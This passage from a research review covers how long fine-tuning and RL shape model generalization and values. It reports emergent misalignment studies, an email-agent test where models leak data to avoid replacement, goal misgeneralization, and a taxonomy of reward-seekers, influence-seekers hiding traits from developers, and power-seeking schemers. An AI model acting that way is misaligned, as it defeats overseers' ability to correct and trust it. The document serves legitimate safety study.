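Longer training didn't damage all of the smaller model's abilities in the same way. Its instruction-following score fell from 54.2 to 47.3 by checkpoint 600 and to 39.4 by checkpoint 2,400. Its truthfulness score fell from 59.9 to 49.4 by checkpoint 600 but then stayed about the same.

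### When longer fine-tuning helps

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite pattern. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with long, correct step-by-step solutions. After one epoch, the model was better at maths but worse at following instructions. After eight epochs, most of its scores outside maths were higher than before fine-tuning. Its score rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA, from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 64.2% to 68.9% on instruction following. But it also became more likely to answer harmful requests.

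Stopping after one epoch would have given the false impression that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't generalize. Repetition seemed to help the model learn from long solutions. With the same batch size and number of steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave better results on most tests than one pass over 20,000.

Training for too long could still lower scores. With 16 epochs and a gradually falling learning rate, most scores held steady or kept improving. With a constant rate, some out-of-distribution scores fell late in training, and with twice that rate they fell broadly. Maths scores also fell at the doubled rate, so an in-distribution test would have revealed the decline, unlike in the card game.

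The results also depended on the quality of the solutions and the size of the model. When Ren and colleagues trained the model on the same questions with short human solutions of mixed quality, its programming score fell to 20.4%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse, even with the long solutions. Model size may partly explain why the smaller models that Jin and colleagues fine-tuned on Open-R1 did not recover, but the two studies also used different data and training settings.

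### Earlier evidence from image models

A similar disagreement had already come up in computer vision. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared thousands of image models and found that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy usually rose together. On suitably scaled axes, the results fell close to a straight line. Checkpoints from different points in training followed the same line, so stopping early lowered both kinds of accuracy.

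The exceptions included a dataset of tissue samples from several hospitals. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on samples from a new hospital.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, used this line as a baseline. They studied "effective robustness", which is how much better a model does on OOD images than its in-distribution accuracy predicts:

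$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{OOD accuracy} - \beta(\text{in-distribution accuracy})$$

Here $\beta$ is the prediction from the line. In pretrained models, effective robustness rose during fine-tuning, peaked and then mostly disappeared, even though out-of-distribution accuracy was still rising.

An example with invented scores shows how effective robustness can fall while OOD accuracy rises. By their formula for CIFAR-10 and a newer test set of similar photographs, a model that scores 90% on CIFAR-10 should score about 79.5% on the newer, OOD set. If it scores 83% there, its effective robustness is about 3.5 points. If more training raises the two scores to 95% and 88%, the predicted OOD score rises to about 87.8%, and effective robustness falls to about 0.2 points. A decline in effective robustness is therefore different from OOD forgetting, in which OOD accuracy falls.

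*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) did find lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy with full fine-tuning, but by comparing two training methods. Full fine-tuning adjusted the whole network, while linear probing trained only a final classifier and left the rest of the pretrained network unchanged. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning had higher average in-distribution accuracy (85% against 83%) but lower OOD accuracy (59% against 66%).

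The paper uses a linear model to explain why fine-tuning can lower accuracy on unusual inputs. Fine-tuning changes the network's features along directions that appear in the training data, but not along others. The classifier adapts to the changed features, so it works less well on unusual inputs, which still produce the old features. Training the classifier first and then the whole network reduces this mismatch, and it raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 10 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

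The problem depends on the pretrained features being good and the new images differing greatly from the training images. When the test images resembled the training images, full fine-tuning did better on both tests. A later comparison, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), found higher out-of-distribution accuracy with full fine-tuning (73%) than with linear probing (61%).

### What decides between the two patterns

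The effect of fine-tuning on wider ability depends largely on whether learning the training task better also helps on new cases. In many of the image tests, a dog kept the same label when the photograph came from another source, so learning to recognise dogs better helped on both sets of images. In the card game, every training example reinforced the value 10, but the test required different values. Fine-tuning improved the model's arithmetic but also made it more likely to use the wrong numbers, which can explain why OOD accuracy first rose and then fell.

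Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can make out-of-distribution accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rises.

The training method also affects how well models handle harder questions. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models to answer questions about what a character believes, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the training task was similar, at 93% for supervised fine-tuning and 95% for reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning did 9 points better when the models were tested on what one character thinks another believes.

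A pretrained model also has more ability to lose than a network trained from scratch. The latter starts with none, so learning the task often improves its performance on related tests. A language model can already follow many kinds of instructions before fine-tuning, and training on a narrow dataset doesn't reward it for keeping that ability.

### Choosing a checkpoint without the right test

A developer can choose the checkpoint with the best in-distribution test score if out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy, but if OOD accuracy falls instead, that checkpoint may be one of the worst for new situations. Only an OOD test can show which is happening, and the developer may not have a suitable one.

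A fixed stopping point won't solve this. Across the three tasks that Jin and colleagues studied, OOD accuracy peaked between checkpoints 45 and 140 for Llama and between 95 and 650 for Qwen. Sometimes no checkpoint is good enough. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning never matched the OOD accuracy of linear probing when the pretrained features were good and the new images were very different.

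A developer who uses the same OOD test to choose a checkpoint and to report its accuracy will tend to overstate that accuracy. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 15% and each is tested on 234 different hands. The best score would be about 18.6% on average, by chance. Lin and colleagues chose their checkpoints by average performance on the tests in their results, so their scores may be somewhat too high for the same reason. A developer can avoid this by using one set of OOD examples to choose the checkpoint and another to report its accuracy.

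Answer length can be a warning sign that doesn't require a full out-of-distribution test. Ren and colleagues found that answers grew longer early in training, shortened as performance recovered, and grew longer again when the most aggressive training made the model worse. But answer length is only a rough guide, and it would be less useful for tasks with short answers.

A developer can also change instructions that stayed the same throughout training and check whether the model follows the new ones. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, such tests exposed the problem while in-distribution accuracy was still high. The tests need few resources to run, but to design them a developer must know which parts of the training data never varied.

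## What prolonged fine-tuning does to a model's values

Fine-tuning can change a model's conduct as well as its abilities. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. When asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes endorsed harming people or letting AI take over the world, although nothing of the kind appeared in the training data. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. They have since produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial and legal advice.

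### Stopping before misalignment appears

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) argue that much of this misalignment comes from training past convergence on the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also lower safety scores, so they trained a second copy of each model on secure code. They counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure copy scored significantly worse than the secure one.

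The test consisted of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed this one with "end the friendship". The copy trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun and pulling the trigger. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated every completion from 0 to 10.

GPT-4o became misaligned, but only 2 of the 12 open models did so in both of two runs with different random seeds. Three more did so in one run. For each of these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure copy was not significantly worse than the secure one, and measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by then.

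| Run | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped early and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

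The two DeepSeek-V3.1 runs are the most convincing, because the model had almost finished learning the task by step 8, with most of the training still to come. In the three models that became misaligned in only one run, the difference became significant near the end, so there was little misalignment to avoid. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that a checkpoint is safe. Schreiber and Goldstein picked the latest checkpoint that passed their test, which favours checkpoints that passed by luck.

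All of this happened within about 40 optimization steps, a single pass over the data, so "overtraining" here means training for a few dozen steps past convergence. The ratings are also rough. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini scored the same 100 completions, their agreement was 0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is enough to detect a large average difference, but not to tell exactly when it began.

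Early stopping worked much less well when the models were trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code. All 12 models tested became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and no run had a safe checkpoint that kept 90% of the task performance. This is probably because the misalignment test includes questions about human safety, so a model that learns to give dangerous medical advice is also learning to fail the test.

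OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 3% of its default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance and lost 76.5% of its misalignment. Checking a model's general behavior during fine-tuning therefore takes developers little effort and may save the model, provided that the task is not closely related to the harm they worry about.

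### Why the trait spreads instead of narrowing

In the regression experiments, long training led networks to a narrower rule. By analogy, a model trained for longer on insecure code should learn the narrower rule of writing insecure code but behaving normally otherwise. In emergent misalignment, extra training instead spreads misaligned behavior to questions unrelated to code.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared general misalignment with misalignment limited to the topic of the training data. Models learned the narrow form only when the researchers added a penalty to the loss. General misalignment had a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations. They conclude that it is the more stable and efficient solution. It also affected the model's predictions on pretraining data more, which suggests that it uses something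 the model had already learned.

This is consistent with the loss-complexity tradeoff. To misbehave only when writing code, a model needs both the bad behaviour and a way to recognise when to use it. Training doesn't reward learning to recognise when, because every example calls for the bad behaviour. The broad solution may therefore be simpler and have lower loss, in which case the free energy formula would favour it however long training lasts. This differs from regression, where the specialised rule had the lower loss.

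A narrow solution could in principle give exactly the same answers to the training prompts as the broad one. The broad solution's lower loss therefore probably reflects what fine-tuning can reach with a limited change to the model, not what the model could represent. Robustness to perturbations doesn't measure complexity directly either, because it also depends on sharpness. The formula may explain the result, but nobody has confirmed this by measuring the complexity (LLC) of the two solutions.

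The account does predict that examples on which broad misbehaviour is wrong should make the narrow solution win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of 5,400 training examples are ordinary questions with good answers, and that a broadly misaligned model has an extra loss of 2 on each. Its average loss rises by 0.02, or 108 over the whole dataset. The formula multiplies the LLC by $\log n$, and $\log 5{,}400$ is about 8.6. If the two solutions otherwise fit equally well, the narrow one therefore has the lower free energy as long as its LLC is no more than about 12.6 higher.

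The formula does not explain why misalignment would come late. If the broad solution is better from the start, the trait should spread from the start. It may do so, but at first too weakly to detect. Or the task score may stop rising before the loss stops falling. Schreiber and Goldstein measured whether the model's code was insecure, and a model can reach the maximum score on such a test while training still makes it more confident in its bad answers. Similarly, copying already gave the networks that labelled handwritten characters the right labels, but the loss kept pushing them towards a different solution.

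### How far it spreads

The broad solution may not be fully general. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that harmful behavior spreads less to questions further from the training data. They recorded the original model's internal activations on the fine-tuning prompts and on 822 questions that people had asked chatbots. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to questions whose activations were closer to the average for the training prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

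They also challenge the claim by Soligo and colleagues that different bad datasets produce the same internal direction of misalignment. In one Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. When the researchers rewrote the same content as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by about half on average.

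This still fits the comparison between a broad and a narrow solution, since both kinds of dataset affected the model's answers to questions well outside their topic. But it means there are probably several broad solutions, and that the training data influence which one a model learns.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each model on harmful examples from one of 12 combinations of topic and task, such as medical advice or summaries of sports texts, and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread easily from one topic to another but less easily from one kind of task to another. A model trained to give bad medical advice is therefore more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading medical summary. Testing a fine-tuned model on new topics is not enough if all the prompts set the same kind of task.

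In a small model trained on an artificial language that the same researchers designed, misalignment spread furthest from the tasks the model had learned best before the harmful fine-tuning. If that held for large models, longer training at an earlier stage could make a later mistake more harmful. But the result is a correlation across six tasks, and the researchers did not vary how long the model trained on each.

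Good behaviour can spread in the same way. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on realistic scenarios that call for beneficial traits improved results on dozens of tests, including in areas the training did not cover.

Developers have difficulty predicting which traits will change together. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) make this the main question of *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained models on each of 49 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution for its models, then measured the change in 66 values. How similar two values sounded in writing barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). Comparing the model's activations as it acted on each value gave better predictions (0.45), though still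 far below the 0.89 that a comparison of this kind could reach at best. A developer who reads through a list of intended values and finds no conflict has therefore learned little about what training on them will do.

### Steps, loss and optimisers

Schreiber and Goldstein describe misalignment as emerging after the model has learned the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) instead relate it to the training loss in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. In most of their runs with Qwen and Phi-4 models, misalignment rose steadily as the loss on the narrow dataset fell.

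They then looked for a way to fit the data equally well with less misalignment. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. A schedule could have moved the model from the broad solution to a narrow one. But among runs with a similar or lower loss, none was clearly better aligned, and the apparent differences shrank as they tested on more questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the schedules may not have reached a different solution.

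These results are compatible with early stopping, since a model stopped early has a higher loss. But on this evidence, a developer who stops early gives up some fit to the training data in return for less misalignment. This is worthwhile only if the last part of that fit has little practical value, which was often true for insecure code but not for medical advice.

The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns the loss into changes to the parameters, can affect how much misalignment a model develops at a given loss. In 2026, a researcher who posts as Jason worked with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney to fine-tune Qwen3 models of four sizes on four harmful datasets, using four optimisers. The rate of misalignment differed sevenfold between optimisers. Muon preserved alignment best, and Lion did worst. Lower loss brought more misalignment, as Zhang and colleagues found, but the rate still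 differed between optimisers at the same loss. Learning rate and batch size seemed to affect misalignment only by changing the final loss.

If that is right, the low learning rate that Schreiber and Goldstein used on GPT-4o may have worked like early stopping, because the model learned less in the same number of steps.

Jason and his co-authors trace part of the optimiser effect to how evenly the update is spread across directions. Like most of the experiments here, theirs used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Lion and the widely used Adam concentrated the change in a few directions, while Muon spread it over many. A penalty that favoured an even spread made models trained with Adam and Lion better aligned with almost no increase in loss, and with Adam it removed all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. This fits the idea that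 the broad solution is the simple one, since a change in few directions is simpler in at least one sense. But plain stochastic gradient descent concentrated its changes most, and the same penalty made its results worse.

The two studies had different results on model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. In Jason's tests of 12 models from three families, with up to 235 billion parameters, size made no consistent difference above 1 billion parameters. The results may differ because the correlation for code rests on 13 models and depends heavily on the few above 200 billion parameters, one of which was nearly three times as large as Jason's largest. Schreiber and Goldstein also set a separate learning rate for each model, so some of their larger models may have fitted the data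 more closely. Until someone compares models of different sizes at the same loss, small size alone is not a good reason to consider a model safe.

### Hallucination as an early warning

Some changes appear before malice does. *Emergent Misalignment: Tracking the Emergence and Evolution of Misaligned Traits* reports tests of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at every checkpoint during fine-tuning on flawed medical and mathematical data. With medical data, hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) rose about 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious answers did. With mathematical data, hallucination rose but malicious answers did not.

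The paper suggests monitoring hallucination as a warning sign in fields such as medicine. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found that hallucination increases with any fine-tuning, benign or malicious, so an alarm based on it would often go off during harmless training. A developer could still use it to decide when to start running slower and more expensive tests of the model's behavior.

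The disagreement over when misalignment appears is thus partly about what counts as misalignment. A developer who counts false statements will find it early in training, while one who looks for threats and power-seeking will find it late or not at all.

### Penalising drift

Instead of stopping early, a developer can try to hold the model's general conduct in place while it learns the task. The usual method adds a penalty for drifting from the original model on a set of alignment prompts $A$:

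$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x \in A}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time. If refusals fall to 90%, the divergence is about 0.14. If they fall to 50%, it is about 1.61, more than eleven times as large, so the penalty discourages large changes much more than small ones.

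Soligo and colleagues used this kind of penalty to train a narrowly misaligned model. The penalty raises the broad solution's loss on prompts where the broad and narrow solutions differ, which the harmful dataset never does.

Adding good examples to the training data has worked less well than a KL penalty. In one study, researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice, using about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers to protect its conduct elsewhere. When they mixed these examples into the training data, the model learned to answer those prompts well but still became broadly misaligned. It had learned to misbehave everywhere except on prompts like these, a third solution that the two-way comparison leaves out. Giving the examples enough weight to prevent this made the model worse at its task. A KL penalty on the same prompts gave a better balance,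 which improved further with longer training. The penalty probably works better because it pushes the model to keep its whole distribution of answers, not just to produce one approved text.

Prolonged training can also defeat a penalty on changes inside the model, rather than in its answers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested such a penalty in *BLOCK-EM*. They compared an ordinary Llama model with one they had made misaligned, and identified 20 internal features that could both cause and remove the misbehaviour. They then fine-tuned the ordinary model with a penalty on strengthening those features in the harmful direction. When training lasted a single epoch on each of six harmful datasets, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average with little loss of task performance, a better balance than a KL penalty achieved.

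But when they trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not prevent this. They then found new features in the same layer that could control the misbehaviour, and adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower. They attribute the return to the model learning another route to the same behaviour. This is direct evidence that duration matters, and it is what the tradeoff would predict. As long as the broad solution reduces the loss, penalising one way of implementing it still leaves training pressure towards others.

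A penalty on the model's answers is harder to get around on the prompts it covers, but it doesn't help with prompts that differ too much from them. A developer who relies on it needs alignment prompts close to the situations where the model will be used, and an original model whose behavior is worth preserving, since the penalty will also preserve its faults.

Repairing a model afterwards may be easier than mixing good examples into the harmful training data. Askin and colleagues took models that they had misaligned on one kind of task and fine-tuned them on good examples of another. Misalignment fell almost to zero in most cases, whichever tasks they used. A later repair includes no harmful examples, which keep pushing the model towards the broad solution during mixed training. However, the repair may also remove what the original fine-tuning was meant to teach.

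### The same cheeses, different values

A drift penalty preserves a model's existing behavior. A developer may instead want to teach a model a new value from a limited set of examples, and those examples may fit more than one value.

Li, Wichers and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this with cheese preferences in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). Before any fine-tuning, they trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on a different set of documents about how the model should behave. One set explained certain cheese preferences by the value of affordability, the other by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie.

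The model trained on documents about affordability came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese data fit both values equally well, so the loss was the same for either one, and the earlier documents determined which value each model learned. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect.

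The method, which trains on such documents between pretraining and fine-tuning, also worked on a more serious test. In this test, the model acts as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking data. Qwen2.5-32B took such actions in 68% of cases, but only 5% after training on documents that explained the intended values and then on examples of good conversations. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54% to 7%.

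In one comparison, the documents' advantage shrank as the number of example conversations increased from 1,250 to 80,000 and the documents stayed the same. At the high end, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, provided that the examples included written reasoning. Both versions were close to zero by then, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

Other experiments suggest that later training can easily undo the effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who minimise cost. All the models then trained on 8,192 example decisions that fit both motives. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air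 followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had trained on the cost documents.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and cost-minimising from 92% to 46%. The 164 examples had more effect than about 190 million tokens of documents. This fits the tradeoff. The documents can make one motive easier to learn, but they matter most when both motives give the same loss, and even a few conflicting examples make the losses differ.

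Plain instruction-tuning may also remove the effect. In a separate experiment, researchers used 3,000 documents to teach a model compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained with instructions instead. This advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction-tuning.

The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time after training on the charter documents and 19% of the time without that training. It learned the other five fully in both cases. The researchers caution that their recipe may be worse than those leading companies use, and that they ran most conditions only once.

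A developer who relies on earlier training to settle what ambiguous examples mean therefore has to check that later training doesn't contradict it, even in 2% of examples. Talking to the finished model would not reveal a failure. After training with 2% conflicting examples, the charter-trained model's answers still showed knowledge of the rules and favored them over profit about as often as before, and the only change was in which crews it chose.

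## What prolonged reinforcement learning does to an agent's goals

Reinforcement learning rewards a model only for its behavior, so the model can learn any goal that leads to high reward in training, including one the developers never intended. As with other shortcuts, longer training pushes the model to drop such a goal only if pursuing it sometimes lowers the reward.

### The agent that ran right

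In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

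Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Llama failed similarly in the card game, where it still played well but by the old rule. They argue that goal misgeneralization can be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than a less capable one.

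In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent did not reliably learn to seek the coin despite training for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin on the right. It got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident, and the paper suggests that the small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent missed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

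Varying the coin's position worked much better. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, it kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

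### Regret in place of loss

These experiments compare finished agents, so they don't show how an agent's goal changes during training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues followed the change step by step and extended the free energy formula to explain it.

Their measure of performance is regret, the difference between the best average reward available and the average reward the agent earns:

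$$G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the agent's parameters, which determine its policy (its rule for choosing actions). Regret takes the place of the loss in the formula:

$$F_n(U) \approx n\,G_n(u) + \lambda(u)\log n$$

Here $n$ is now the number of episodes, or complete attempts at the task, and $\lambda$ is still the LLC. As before, more experience shifts the balance from simple policies to complex ones that perform better.

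Because reinforcement learning has no correct answers to which a model could assign probabilities, Elliott and colleagues base their extension on regret, with a policy's weight falling exponentially as its regret grows. An agent's experience also depends on its own actions, so they adjust for which policy produced each episode. If the policy being evaluated would produce an episode twice as often as the policy that produced it, that episode counts double.

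The proof covers optimal policies in environments where no episode can earn more than the best expected reward. This condition holds, for example, if the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy. For the suboptimal policies that an agent passes through during training, the formula needs a further condition that researchers have to check case by case. The proof also does not cover ordinary training by gradient descent, so the experiment tests a prediction that the theory suggests but does not guarantee.

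### From the corner to the cheese

The agent is a mouse in an 11 by 11 grid, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. A discount factor $\gamma$ reduces this reward for each extra step. With $\gamma$ at 0.98, reaching the cheese is worth 0.92 in 5 steps and 0.75 in 15, so a slow route also adds to regret.

The cheese could be anywhere in a share $\alpha$ of episodes and was in the top-left corner in the rest. In the main run, $\alpha$ was 0.6, so the cheese was in the corner about 40% of the time, although a caption in the paper puts it at about a third. The mouse went through three policies, and the table shows the average LLC estimate for each, from 25 runs with the same settings.

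| Policy | What the mouse does | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Up and left | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Corner | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can | 126 |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

Regret stayed nearly level for long periods, then fell quickly as the mouse changed policy, and the LLC jumped at the same time. The LLC estimates varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 85 for the cheese policy, but the policies' averages are far apart. These results are more direct evidence than Carroll and colleagues had for the regression networks, where the jump in complexity was often faint or absent.

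The pattern depends on the settings, which Elliott and colleagues chose because they most often produced both changes. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\alpha$ at 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse skipped the corner policy and went from moving up and left to seeking the cheese.

Longer training helped because the mouse missed reward under the corner policy whenever the cheese was not on its route. The shortcut was simpler, but the general solution earned more reward, as with the coloured digits when colour was an unreliable cue. If training had stopped at checkpoint 2,000 of the main run, the mouse would still have been heading for the corner, and a tester could have concluded that it had permanently learned the wrong goal.

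Incentives don't fully explain when the mouse changes to the corner policy. Elliott and colleagues argue that it has more to gain by leaving the up-and-left policy when the cheese is more often away from the corner, but a formula they fitted to their runs predicts a later change in that case. With $\gamma$ at 0.98, the formula predicts the change at about 850 training steps when $\alpha$ is 0.4 and about 1,060 when $\alpha$ is 0.7.

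### If the cheese were almost always in the corner

The corner policy loses reward only in episodes where the cheese could be anywhere. If it loses $d$ on average in those episodes, its regret is higher than that of the cheese policy by $\alpha d$. The formula then favours the cheese policy once

$$\frac{n}{\log n} > \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\alpha d}$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in LLC, about 203 in the experiment. The table uses this figure and an invented value of 0.5 for $d$.

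| Share of episodes with the cheese placed anywhere | Difference in regret | Episodes needed to favour the cheese policy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.3 | 5,900 |
| 6% | 0.03 | 75,900 |
| 0.6% | 0.003 | 928,000 |

Each time the varied episodes become ten times rarer, the change takes 12 or 13 times as much experience. Nobody has worked out how $n$ corresponds to steps of gradient descent, so the counts are not forecasts for a real agent. If the cheese is always in the corner, the difference in regret is zero and no amount of training favours the cheese policy. Elliott and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same environment in which agents trained this way headed for the corner wherever the cheese was.

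The long delays for rare exceptions are a prediction, since the runs reported in detail used values of $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.7. The CoinRun result with 2% of levels suggests that the delay can be manageable. But the formula leaves out an obstacle that a real agent faces. The training method used for the mouse multiplies each update by the reward that follows, so the mouse learns nothing from an episode in which it never finds the cheese. If it always ran straight to the corner, it would learn nothing from the episodes where the cheese is somewhere else, which are the ones that could correct it.

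Elliott and colleagues draw a wider conclusion for AI safety, by argument rather than experiment. Their theory suggests that an agent that falls short of the best policy may have a different and simpler policy. Developers tend to assume that such an agent has an unfinished version of the best policy, so more training should close the gap. But if the intended policy is complex and earns only slightly more reward than the simpler one, even a very long training run may not reach it.

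### What gets stronger during training

A mouse in a grid has few possible goals, but a language model trained on thousands of tasks could develop many different motivations that all earn high reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to reason about which of these will develop. The paper presents an argument and reports no experiments to test it.

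They treat a motivation as a pattern inside the model that favours actions likely to bring about some outcome. Training strengthens motivations whose actions cause those motivations to be selected. In the simplest case, these are the actions that earn the most reward. The motivations a model ends up with also depend on a prior, which is everything else that makes some motivations more likely than others. It includes what the model learned in pretraining and any bias towards motivations that are simple or need little reasoning.

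A small flaw in the reward can override a strong prior towards the intended motivation if training lasts long enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of the intended motivation over one that also exploits grading mistakes. If each unit of training shifts the odds by 1% towards exploiting mistakes, they will be even after about 460 units and 99 to 1 the other way after about 920.

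If two motivations earn exactly the same reward, this calculation leaves their relative odds unchanged, however long training lasts. Real training may still favour one over the other. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model tries first can determine the one it ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris likewise point out that many current models probably never learn some cheats that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them during training.

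### How the candidates would behave in deployment

Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from a reward model (a separate network trained to judge answers). Some of the tests contain mistakes. An agent that simply does what its user wants will lose reward on those tests, so it is not the best adapted to this training. Developers can reduce this conflict by fixing the tests, or by changing the training instructions to ask for the behaviour that earns reward.

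One motivation that does earn the maximum is reward-seeking, in which the agent works out what will score well and does it. Another possibility is an "optimal kludge", a collection of narrower drives that together earn just as much. The coding agent might have one drive to pass tests, including faulty ones, and another to write in the style the reward model prefers, neither of which requires it to think about reward.

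The table compares these two with other candidates. They could all behave almost identically in training, so the differences in the last column are predictions about what would happen afterwards.

| Candidate | What it pursues | Probable behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Intended motivation | What the user or developer asks for | Keeps doing what they ask |
| Optimal kludge | Many narrow aims, each suited to some contexts | Often much the same as in training, but hard to predict in new contexts |
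| Reward-seeker | High reward on the current task | Does whatever it expects a grader to reward, and may act as if still in training |
| Influence-seeker | Continued influence over the model's behaviour | Behaves acceptably and hides traits that developers would remove |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that deployment would help it reach | Tries to gain lasting power |

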